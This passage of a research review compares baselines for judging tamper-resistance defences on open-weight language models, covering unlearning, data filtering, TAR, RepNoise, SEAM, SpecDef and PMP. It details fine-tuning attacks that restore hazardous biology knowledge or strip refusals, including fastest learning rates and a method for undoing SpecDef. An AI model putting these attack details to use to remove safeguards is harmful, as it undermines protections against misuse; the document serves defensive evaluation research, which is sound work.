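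For a model near the frontier, another open release will probably end the protection sooner. Epoch AI's estimate that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 compares them with closed models, but it suggests how quickly other developers could match a protected open model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that highly capable models will remain expensive to train. That may well hold for whatever counts as highly capable in a given year, but a defence on an already published model has to protect a fixed ability, such as answering a particular set of virology questions, and the assumption is much less safe there.

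## Is a model trained without the restricted data a better reference?

Random weights are a poor reference for a protected language model because a fresh network lacks the general ability that the protected model keeps. A filtered model, which has the same design and is trained on the same general text without the restricted material, is a fairer comparison. Its general ability is about the same as the protected model's, but it never learned what the defence is supposed to have removed.

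### The standard from machine unlearning

The idea comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. The original motive was privacy, because people may ask a company to delete their data, and a model trained on that data can still carry traces of it. The sure way to remove those traces is to train a new model from random weights on everything except the deleted examples. This usually costs too much, so researchers look for cheaper methods and judge them by how closely the resulting models match the retrained one.

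Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, give the formal version. Training involves chance, so retraining and unlearning each produce a range of possible models. An unlearning method meets the standard if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\text{unlearned} \in B] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two swapped. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, no test of any kind can tell which procedure produced a given model. That includes fine-tuning it and watching how fast it learns. For neural networks, the only known ways to achieve this exactly involve retraining.

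Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, turn the standard into a test for attacks. The evaluator fine-tunes the protected and filtered models on the same data $D$ and measures both on restricted examples outside $D$. The protected model passes if

$$P(D) \le Q(D)$$

where $P(D)$ is its score and $Q(D)$ is the filtered model's. With random weights as the reference, the evaluator asks whether the released weights are still worth using. With a filtered model, the evaluator asks whether the protected model relearns as slowly as one that never knew.

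The filtered model also splits the advantage of the released weights in two:

$$U - S = (U - Q) + (Q - S)$$

The part $U - Q$ comes from restricted knowledge, which a defence can try to remove, and the part $Q - S$ comes from general ability, which the defender wants to keep. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a fresh network scores 25% on a multiple-choice test, a filtered model 40% and the unprotected model 70%. A protected model that scores 40% may have lost everything it knew about the restricted subject, yet its retained advantage is a third, which would suggest that the defence partly failed.

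Unlike $S$, $Q$ doesn't limit what a defence can achieve. An attacker can overwrite released weights with random numbers, but can't turn them into a filtered model without repeating most of the pre-training. A defence that removed knowledge and also made training harder could hold an attacker below $Q$, so a result below $Q$ wouldn't mean that the attack was faulty.

### Forgotten images that came back

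Siddiqui and colleagues used small image classifiers because they were practical to retrain. They trained a ResNet-18 on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They chose the least typical ones because a model will usually classify a typical aeroplane picture correctly even if that picture wasn't in its training data. A model retrained without the 500 pictures classified slightly under half of them correctly.

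Several unlearning methods lowered the original model's accuracy on the 500 forgotten images to about 50%, the same as the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the retained images alone. For some methods, accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed near 50% after the same fine-tuning. If the retained images had taught the classifiers to recognise odd aeroplanes, the retrained model would have improved too, so the information must have survived in the weights of the unlearned models that recovered.

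Methods that moved the weights further from their original values generally resisted fine-tuning better. One of the most resistant methods simply added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retained images, though it lost some accuracy on new images. The pattern also held for CIFAR-100 and for a larger network.

Restricted knowledge in a language model is harder to define than a set of 500 pictures. Facts about a virus may appear in thousands of documents, and a model can work some of them out from others. The experiment therefore can't show how much a language model would recover. But it shows that an evaluator can't judge removal by the score before fine-tuning, and needs the retrained model to interpret the score afterwards.

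### The same answers from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested what happens when a protected model already gives the same answers as a filtered model, which is trained without the restricted data. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a filtered model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the filtered model's output probabilities in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. In a second experiment, they tried to remove the models' ability to multiply and divide while keeping their ability to add and subtract.

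Next, they fine-tuned the models on the removed subject for 500 steps at several learning rates, and drew each model's curve from the most successful attack at each point. The model that had originally been trained on the subject relearned it quickly. The filtered model's curve rose much more slowly, and the order was the same at every learning rate. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, closely followed the filtered model's curve. All three had behaved almost identically before the attack.

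This suggests a defence in which the developer first suppresses the restricted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the resulting model into a randomly initialised network. The new network learns the suppressed model's behaviour but doesn't inherit the knowledge hidden in the old weights. In some cases its relearning curve came close to the filtered model's. The result depended on how well the unlearning worked. The best method left a model with 80% accuracy on the arithmetic it should keep and 1.3% on the arithmetic it should lose. Another method left a model with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling that model gave less resistance to relearning.

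Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed weights only partly before distilling into them:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. They measured the resulting robustness as

$$\frac{P_{\text{distilled}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

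where each $P$ is performance after relearning. A value of 0 means no improvement on suppression alone, and 1 means resistance equal to the filtered model's. Subtracting the value from 1 gives a version of retained advantage, with the filtered model in place of the scratch baseline and the suppressed model in place of the unprotected one.

Damaging the model more made it more robust, but repairing it then took more computation. In the language experiment, robustness and computation rose roughly in proportion. At the strongest setting, the method matched the filtered model using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining would have taken. It reduced labelling even more, since only 0.01% of the pre-training data needed labels.

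The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion weights. Lee and colleagues tested it on WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge questions that Tamirisa and colleagues also used. Partial damage and distillation slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained too little, because they distilled on data equal to only 0.015% of Gemma's pre-training corpus, compared with 20% to 35% in the small experiments. They also had no Gemma trained without the hazardous data, so they couldn't measure how close the method came to producing a model that had never learned it.

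### Filtering at 6.9 billion weights

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models large enough to answer such questions. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, one on the full text and the others on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms. The strong version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main training stage and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. The weak version differed only in the final stage, where a small language model reviewed the flagged documents and put many back.

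O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, many of which can be guessed from the answer options. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the other 868 questions, and on a version of the test that doesn't show the options.

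| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable questions | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filtered models showed no clear loss of general abilities outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after pre-training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, just as the retained images had not helped Siddiqui and colleagues' retrained classifier.

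The attack used about one token for every 1,800 used in pre-training. This ratio somewhat understates the attack's strength, because only a small part of any general training text concerns biological threats, and the attacker has to replace only that part. The ratio does show how little of the possible range of attack sizes the test covered. It doesn't show what a billion tokens would do, or whether the filtered model would eventually catch up with the unfiltered one.

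The absolute cost is more worrying. One attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or roughly $100 at the $3 per processor-hour assumed earlier. Training one of these models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours, or $47,000. The experiment therefore tested attackers who spent about 1/460 of the cost of training from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be good data rather than computation, and note that creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. The papers in those datasets came from PubMed, a public database, so an attacker who used only the papers might pay much less.

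Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens to make up for the removal of medical documents, which suggests that a filtered model can also relearn very quickly. But it only had to predict the text of medical papers, which it could partly do by picking up their style and vocabulary. It had also probably learned a good deal of medicine from the documents that remained.

### A re-test that took 126 steps

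Rosati and colleagues reached a much less favourable result with O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model. At the highest learning rate they tried, it passed 60% on WMDP's biology questions after an average of about 126 steps. At a lower rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the test ended after 510 steps. The two studies differ in almost everything except the model:

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
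|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP biology questions |
| Longest run | 10,000 steps | 510 steps |
| Scored on | The 868 less guessable questions, and a version without answer options | 255 other questions from the full test |
| End of the run | Fixed length | When the score passed 60%, the model broke down or the steps ran out |

Learning rate alone can't explain the conflict, because O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two for which Rosati and colleagues report results. The training data is a more likely cause. The filtered model was fine-tuned for 126 steps on about 750 questions from the test later used to score it. Its score rose from 40.8% to 61.8%, whereas the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the biology text, scored only 52.8% before any fine-tuning. A few hundred questions are unlikely to teach more virology than all that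 text, so the fine-tuning probably also taught the model something about the test.

Guessable questions could account for much of the rise. If the model learned to answer all 405 correctly and gained nothing on the other 868, it would score about 55%. To reach 61.8%, it would also have to improve from about 35% to 44% on those 868. Some of them may contain weaker clues, since O'Brien and colleagues excluded a question only if all three models guessed it. With 255 test questions, a single score also has a standard error of about 3 points, and stopping as soon as the score passes 60% tends to select one that is high by chance.

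General familiarity with multiple-choice tests is a poor explanation for the improvement in the re-test. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on nearly 99,000 questions from other subjects, and its score on the 868 questions rose by only 2 points, as did the unfiltered model's. The improvement therefore probably came from something specific to the WMDP questions, either their clues or facts that several of them share.

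Another hint comes from *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning models with suppressed knowledge on ordinary text recovered more than fine-tuning them on questions, by about 5 points for one standard method. The filtered model seems to show the reverse. This would make sense if text mainly reactivates hidden knowledge. The filtered model has little to reactivate, but questions can still teach it how to do well on a particular test.

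The re-test is still relevant, because an attacker may well have questions and answers to train on, and the filtered model's resistance to 300 million tokens of papers didn't carry over to them. The filtered model did take about twice as many steps as the most resistant of nine models with defences added after pre-training, but those nine started from a different and more capable model. The re-test needed the unfiltered twin as a control, fine-tuned on the same questions and scored on the 868 less guessable ones. Without that control, it shows that 60% on WMDP is easy to reach, but not how much filtering the data slowed the attacker down.

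### What a filter misses, and how to contain it

A filtered model is a good reference only if the filter worked. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant. If the filter misses relevant documents, the model trains on some of the restricted data and later relearns it too fast, so a weak defence can match it. Discarding harmless biology has the opposite effect, because the model then relearns too slowly and sets an unfairly strict standard.

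Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, offer some evidence of how much the filter's boundary matters. They trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed the articles classified as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They measured how many biology tokens each model needed during fine-tuning to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the strictly filtered one 92 million, only 8% more. A model that had learned biology and then had it suppressed needed 13 million.

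Their own method is meant to confine what the model learns from restricted documents that a filter misses. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the restricted subject. Text labelled as restricted can change only the reserved part. They switch that part off for text labelled as safe, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can change all the weights, but restricted material within it tends to change mostly the reserved part, which already handles that subject. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

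The resulting model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered one, and kept more general knowledge for a given loss of biology, but it required 6% more computation. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, ordinary filtering quickly lost its effect when even a little Spanish went unlabelled, while this method declined more slowly. Shilov and colleagues also found that less knowledge leaked into the general weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but that range is far too small to establish what would happen in a modern model.

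The method could also reduce the training needed to produce the reference. A developer normally has to pre-train twice to get both an unfiltered model and a filtered one. With removable parts, one run produces the unfiltered model, and removing those parts gives a close approximation of the filtered one.

Another approach is to remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this works better as models grow, tolerates imperfect labels and resists adversarial fine-tuning. The paper still calls filtering a "blunt instrument", because its classifier selects tokens by subject, not by whether they would improve a dangerous ability.

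In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) move hazardous knowledge in existing models into newly added sub-networks, then delete those sub-networks. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, their version of Qwen3.5 rose from 32.4% to 42.8% on WMDP's biology questions, while the best rival method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. They had no Qwen3.5 trained without the hazardous data for comparison, so it is unclear whether the 10-point gain came from leftover knowledge or whether a model that never had that knowledge would have gained as much.

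### What ignorance doesn't prevent

Even perfect filtering removes only the knowledge that a model can't infer from the remaining data. Zhao and colleagues found that for the training examples a model had memorised least, the original model already behaved much like one retrained without them, so there was almost nothing to remove. The same is probably true of restricted facts that follow from ordinary biology. A defended model can match the filtered model perfectly and still let an attacker quickly retrain it on the subject.

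General knowledge should also make relearning faster, and O'Brien and colleagues' models had less of it than most. Their unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72.4%. A filtered version of a stronger model might learn the missing facts from fewer papers. But the finding that token-level filtering works better at larger scale suggests that filtering may also become more valuable as models grow.

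An attacker can also put the missing facts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and found that the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A further defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, blocked this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with passages in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage can also read it without the model, so the model may add little in such cases.

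Filtering seems to help much less with refusals. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models with 1.7 billion weights each, one trained on text without toxic and harmful material. When they fine-tuned both to comply with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and a few examples in the prompt misled it more easily. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. The base model therefore remains the better reference for refusals.

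## How near do current language-model defences come to the baseline?

When outside researchers attack a defended language model, it usually ends up much nearer to the unprotected baseline than its developers reported. Papers that introduce these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but Hossain and colleagues note that second-party tests support only several hundred. The distance to the scratch baseline is harder to establish, because nearly every paper compares the protected model only with the unprotected one. RepNoise, a defence from 2024, is an exception. Its developers also compared it with training from scratch, but they dismissed the result.

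### Blocking the training or wrecking the model

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable. Zloczower and colleagues sort 15 defences by which property each is meant to deny the attacker. Twelve use what they call anchoring, which is meant to stop harmful training from making progress. The other three use self-destruction, which lets harmful training proceed but makes the model's general ability collapse.

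Zloczower and colleagues argue that all 15 defences share a weakness. Each models the attack in a limited way, such as by simulating a short training run or assuming that the weights change by a bounded amount, and nothing maintains the protection after release. Enough further training should therefore move the weights outside the region the defender prepared.

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, is an anchoring defence. Like MLAC, it simulates fine-tuning attacks and changes the starting weights so that the attacks go badly. The defender first scrambles the model's internal activations for restricted text, then minimises

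$$-\lambda_1 \, \mathbb{E}\big[H(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2 \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after up to 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning, $H$ is its uncertainty about the next word of restricted text, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ measures damage to ordinary abilities. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two terms. $H$ is largest when the model gives every word in its vocabulary equal probability, which is roughly how a randomly initialised network behaves.

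The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over 24 to 26 attacks that mostly ran for 500 steps. The last column is the retained advantage, using the accuracy of guessing (25%) as the scratch baseline.

| Restricted subject | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR | Restricted score, unprotected | Restricted score, TAR after attacks | Retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
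| Biosecurity | 67.3%, 54.7% | 70.5% | 35.2% | 0.22 |
| Chemical security | 68.2%, 56.5% | 47.8% | 27.1% | 0.09 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2%, 60.7% | 46.4% | 28.6% | 0.17 |

These are strong results, but the low scores partly reflect damage to the model. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored 39.9% on the biosecurity questions before any fine-tuning, higher than the TAR model scored after attacks designed to teach it the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues confirm that where TAR kept the restricted score low, general ability was also low after the attack. TAR therefore counts as anchoring, but it works partly by self-destruction. Tamirisa and colleagues consider the damage the attacker's problem, but warn that honest users could also ruin the model if their fine-tuning data contained restricted material.

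The protection also depends on which attacks the defender simulated. When the simulations left out attacks that fine-tune on general text before restricted text, those attacks brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to the simulations reduced this to 29.7%. But a real attacker acts after the defender and can try something the simulations left out. TAR resisted attacks consistently for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps the outcome varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. The original tests did not reveal this because a software fault made them reuse orders from the defender's own simulations.

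TAR did much less for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### A language-model defence with a scratch run

RepNoise is another anchoring defence, presented by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*. It tries to remove the information that harmful fine-tuning would build on, by minimising

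$$L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha L_{\text{noise}} - \beta L_{\text{harmful}}$$

The first term preserves performance on harmless text, the second pushes the model's activations for harmful text towards random noise, and the third raises the model's error in predicting harmful text. The change has to reach deep into the network. Leaving the first ten or so layers untouched stopped the defence from working.

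They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. They also trained a randomly initialised network on the same examples:

| Examples | Learning rate | From scratch | Unprotected | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
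| 1,000 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | $6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Taken at face value, these scores imply that an attacker with 10,000 examples should train a model from scratch rather than fine-tune Llama, and that RepNoise gives no protection. The researchers reject that reading, saying that random initialisation isn't a useful control because the fresh network simply mimics harmful text from the dataset.

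They are probably right about the fresh network, but the objection also counts against their measure. Their classifier rates a network trained only on 10,000 harmful exchanges as more harmful than a working chatbot, so it is responding to text that sounds harmful, whether or not the text would help anyone. The low scores for RepNoise show that the attacks failed to produce even harmful-sounding text, but the gap between 0.12 and 0.73 is a poor measure of how much useful help the defence withheld.

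RepNoise preserved permitted uses well. General test scores fell by at most two points, and the protected model learned five harmless writing tasks about as well as the original. However, *Representation Noising* reports that fine-tuning can defeat the defence by combining a higher learning rate with more data, or by using a different set of harmful questions.

### Making harmful training self-destructive

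SEAM takes the other approach. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train a model so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions. If $g_h$ and $g_o$ are those gradients and $\eta$ is the learning rate, one small step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on ordinary text by approximately

$$-\eta \, \|g_h\| \, \|g_o\| \cos(g_h, g_o)$$

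When the gradients oppose each other, the cosine is negative and the error on ordinary text rises. SEAM also raises the initial error on harmful text, so the attacker needs more of these damaging steps. The formula holds only near the weights where the defender measured the gradients, and the gradients may not stay opposed as training continues.

In one test on Llama-2-7B, the attack used categories of harm that the defence had not seen. At the highest learning rate, the unprotected model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and 48.9% for general ability. The model protected by SEAM scored 0% for harmfulness, but its general ability fell to 26.6%, close to the score expected from guessing. At the lowest learning rate, the SEAM model scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% for general ability. Wang and colleagues, in their main experiment, count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while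 general ability stays above 30%, so the SEAM model would narrowly count as compromised here. However, the unprotected model scored 27.1% for harmfulness at the same rate, so SEAM still reduced the harm considerably.

An attacker whose fine-tuning makes the model collapse loses one training run. They still have the original download and can try again with other settings, so self-destruction works only if every setting within their budget leaves the model harmless or useless. By the paper's criterion, SEAM withstood all 11 attacks in the main experiment. It also withstood some attacks adapted to the defence. Wang and colleagues leave for later work attacks that pursue one harmful task while preserving the model's general ability.

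### Continuing the attack for three epochs

Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction that protection erodes with further training. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They then fine-tuned every model on 9,000 harmful exchanges for three epochs, or passes through the data, at each of three learning rates. This gave 72 runs of 3,375 steps on defended models, plus 12 runs on unprotected models. They did not test TAR, RepNoise or SEAM.

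Harmfulness was measured with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for the harmful request. This is closer to what an attacker cares about than the classifier score used in the RepNoise tests. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 (range 0.022 to 0.520). Most of the defended models became more harmful within the first epoch, as the unprotected ones did.

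On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528. No model was trained from scratch for comparison, but its score would hardly change the conclusion. If a fresh network scored 0, the attacker would have kept at least 97% of the unprotected model's advantage over it. Even if the fresh network scored 0.3, which is unlikely, the attacker would have kept at least 94%.

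Some attacks raised the model's general ability as well as its harmfulness. With Vaccine on Llama-2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest rate, while general accuracy rose from 45% to 54%. In other runs, such as those with CTRAP on Zephyr and VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness rose but ability fell.

VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, since its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had cut Zephyr's general accuracy from 66% to 43% before the attack. Guessing would score roughly 25%, so ordinary users would lose more than half of the model's accuracy above that level. Zloczower and colleagues can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack. They also ran each setting only once, so small differences between defences may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the overall direction, which was an increase in all 72 cases.

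### How the learning rate changes the ranking

Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, later re-tested it alongside eight other methods for suppressing hazardous biology, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B. This was the same test that Rosati and colleagues ran on the filtered model, with fine-tuning on WMDP biology questions until the score passed 60% or 510 steps had gone by. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs for five of the nine methods:

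| Model | $10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise and TAR both lasted the full 510 steps, so an evaluator who tested only that rate would have judged both defences successful. At the next rate, RepNoise lasted 40 steps, barely longer than the unprotected model, and TAR lasted 126. GradDiff had the highest average at that rate, but its standard deviation was 248 steps, which is consistent with two attacks succeeding after about 80 steps and a third reaching the 510-step limit. An attacker who repeated the run a few times would probably get past GradDiff sooner than TAR at that rate.

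Attackers can choose the learning rate, so the fairest comparison uses the fastest result for each model. The unprotected model took 10 steps and TAR took 66, or 6.6 times as many. Across all nine methods, the slowdown ranges from 2 to 6.6 times. Judging by the step counts, Rosati and colleagues seem to have checked scores every ten steps, so the unprotected model may have needed fewer than ten and the true slowdowns may be somewhat larger.

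Even so, these attacks take very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack used about 1/460 as much as training their model from scratch. If each step takes roughly the same compute here, 66 steps would use well under a ten-thousandth of the compute for pre-training. Such a slowdown might occasionally matter to an attacker with only a few dollars to spend, but fine-tuning the released weights would still take far less compute than starting over.

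Reaching 60% is an imperfect sign that a model has recovered knowledge. Even the unprotected model began at only 48.2%, so part of each rise probably came from learning how to do this particular test, as with the filtered model. This may also help explain why TAR did much better in its own paper, where many attacks trained on text instead of questions. But a defence still has a serious gap if it fails when the attacker trains on exam questions instead of articles.

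### Worse than scratch and still cheap to undo

Rosati and colleagues also built a defence of their own, SpecDef, which makes ordinary fine-tuning break down while leaving the model's answers unchanged. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. SpecDef enlarges the strongest stretches in a few layers and adds new layers that shrink the same directions by the same factor. If the original matrix is $W = U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the amounts of stretching, and $\tilde\Sigma$ holds the enlarged amounts, then

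$$\big(U \Sigma \tilde\Sigma^{-1} U^\top\big)\big(U \tilde\Sigma V^\top\big) = U \Sigma V^\top = W$$

To see why this disrupts training, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2, and the defender replaces the 2 with two multipliers, 20,000 and 0.0001. The output is the same. But if training then adds 0.001 to the second multiplier, the combined multiplier jumps from 2 to 22, whereas adding 0.001 to the original 2 would have raised it only to 2.001. Fine-tuning has to take extremely small steps to avoid such jumps, and steps that small can be lost to rounding.

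With a multiplier of 10,000, the SpecDef model broke down within ten steps at all five learning rates. Its biology score at that point was 17% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But a multiplier too small can help the attacker. With a multiplier of 1,000, harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate took an average of 33 steps instead of 293 to pass 60% on a harmfulness scale, although the language ability of at least one of the three models suffered badly.

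On a graph of learning curves, the stronger version would lie below a network trained from scratch, and its retained advantage would count as zero. By the re-initialisation argument, such a result means that the evaluator tried too narrow a range of attacks. Here Rosati and colleagues prove that a better attack exists. If $M$ is the largest amount of stretching in the defended network, an attacker who understands the defence can reduce it to

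$$M^{1/k}$$

by making the network about $k$ times larger, without changing its outputs. With $M$ at one million, a threefold increase in size brings the figure down to 100. The defender gains little by choosing a more extreme $M$, because squaring it only doubles the size the attacker needs.

They confirmed this on a model with 360 million weights. To overcome a multiplier of ten million, the attacker needed a network about ten times larger than the defended one, which raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the average training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Apart from this overhead, fine-tuning works at roughly its original speed. The attack therefore takes a few times more memory and time than fine-tuning the unprotected model, even though the standard test makes the released weights look worse than random ones.

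The proof applies to defences that work by slowing down training, under common assumptions about how networks are built. It doesn't show that an attacker could recover knowledge the model never learned, since faster training doesn't supply the missing data. SpecDef blocks permitted fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, a limitation Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. They see its main use as preventing people from accidentally removing safeguards.

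### Pre-training with a secret mask

Unlike the defences above, which modify a finished model, Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP) builds resistance in from the start. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a short warm-up to find the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, then pre-train only those and leave the other 30% fixed. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret the list of which ones were trained, called the mask. Fine-tuning without the mask also changes the 30% that were fixed, which tends to disturb what the rest have learned. Trusted users can get the mask and avoid this.

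Unlike TAR or SEAM, PMP requires no examples of restricted data, because it is meant to hinder every kind of fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared it with the same network pre-trained for the same time without a mask. This gives a well-matched unprotected baseline. The table shows accuracy for the larger of their two models, with 1.1 billion weights, when fine-tuning changed all the weights:

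| Test | Unprotected, before | Unprotected, after | PMP, before | PMP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 50.7% | 83.1% | 50.8% | 76.0% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 36.8% | 86.5% | 38.7% | 78.2% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 50.6% | 79.4% | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Average of nine scores | 38.4% | 68.6% | 42.2% | 59.6% |

Fine-tuning without the mask still raised the average by 17 points, compared with 30 for the unprotected model. Changing the learning rate or training for more epochs did not close the gap. The defence is a real obstacle to fine-tuning, but "non-fine-tunable" overstates its effect.

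Wang and colleagues did not train a fresh network on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the released model's advantage PMP removed. If a fresh network would average 59%, PMP has removed nearly all of the advantage, but if 45%, an attacker keeps more than 60% of it. The tests come with ordinary training sets and the networks are small, so this run would have taken little effort or compute.

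The evidence that PMP preserves ability is also thin. The 1.1-billion-weight model trained on about 164 million tokens, which is very few for its size. Before fine-tuning, both versions did no better than guessing on the three tasks in the table, so these scores can't show whether PMP damages the skills being tested. It is also unclear how well the mask would stay secret. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't identify the trained weights from their gradients, but they assume the attacker knows neither the share of trained weights nor how the mask affects the gradients.

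### Comparisons still missing

| Defence | Reference points in the tests | Later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Unprotected model, random guessing | Passed 60% on biology in 66 to 126 steps at all but the lowest learning rate |
| RepNoise | Unprotected model, network trained from scratch | Passed 60% on biology in 30 to 40 steps at all but the lowest learning rate |
| SEAM | Unprotected model | In neither 2026 re-test |
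| Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP, SDD | Unprotected model, in the test by Zloczower and colleagues | More harmful after three epochs in all 72 runs |
| SpecDef | Unprotected model | Undone by its own developers |
| PMP | Same network pre-trained without the mask | In neither 2026 re-test |

The most useful missing reference for defences that suppress knowledge is a Llama model pre-trained without the hazardous biology data. It is missing because producing one would require another full pre-training run.

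For refusals, the missing comparison is instruction-tuning the base model, which would take much less compute than training from scratch. Meta publishes the base versions of its Llama models, but none of these tests measured how much compute an attacker would need to instruction-tune one.

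## How should an evaluator set the baselines?

An evaluator will misjudge the defence if they do any of the three sets of training runs badly, whether from scratch, from the unprotected model or from the protected one. Whether they overrate or underrate the defence depends on which set went wrong.

### Which way each mistake pushes

In the invented example from earlier, good training gives scores of 60% from scratch, 85% from the unprotected model and 70% from the protected one. The table shows what happens when poor settings lower one of these scores by ten points.

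| Badly tuned run | From scratch | Unprotected | Protected | Gap between baselines | Retained advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 85% | 70% | 25 points | 0.40 |
| Protected | 60% | 85% | 60% | 25 points | 0 |
| Unprotected | 60% | 75% | 70% | 15 points | 0.67 |
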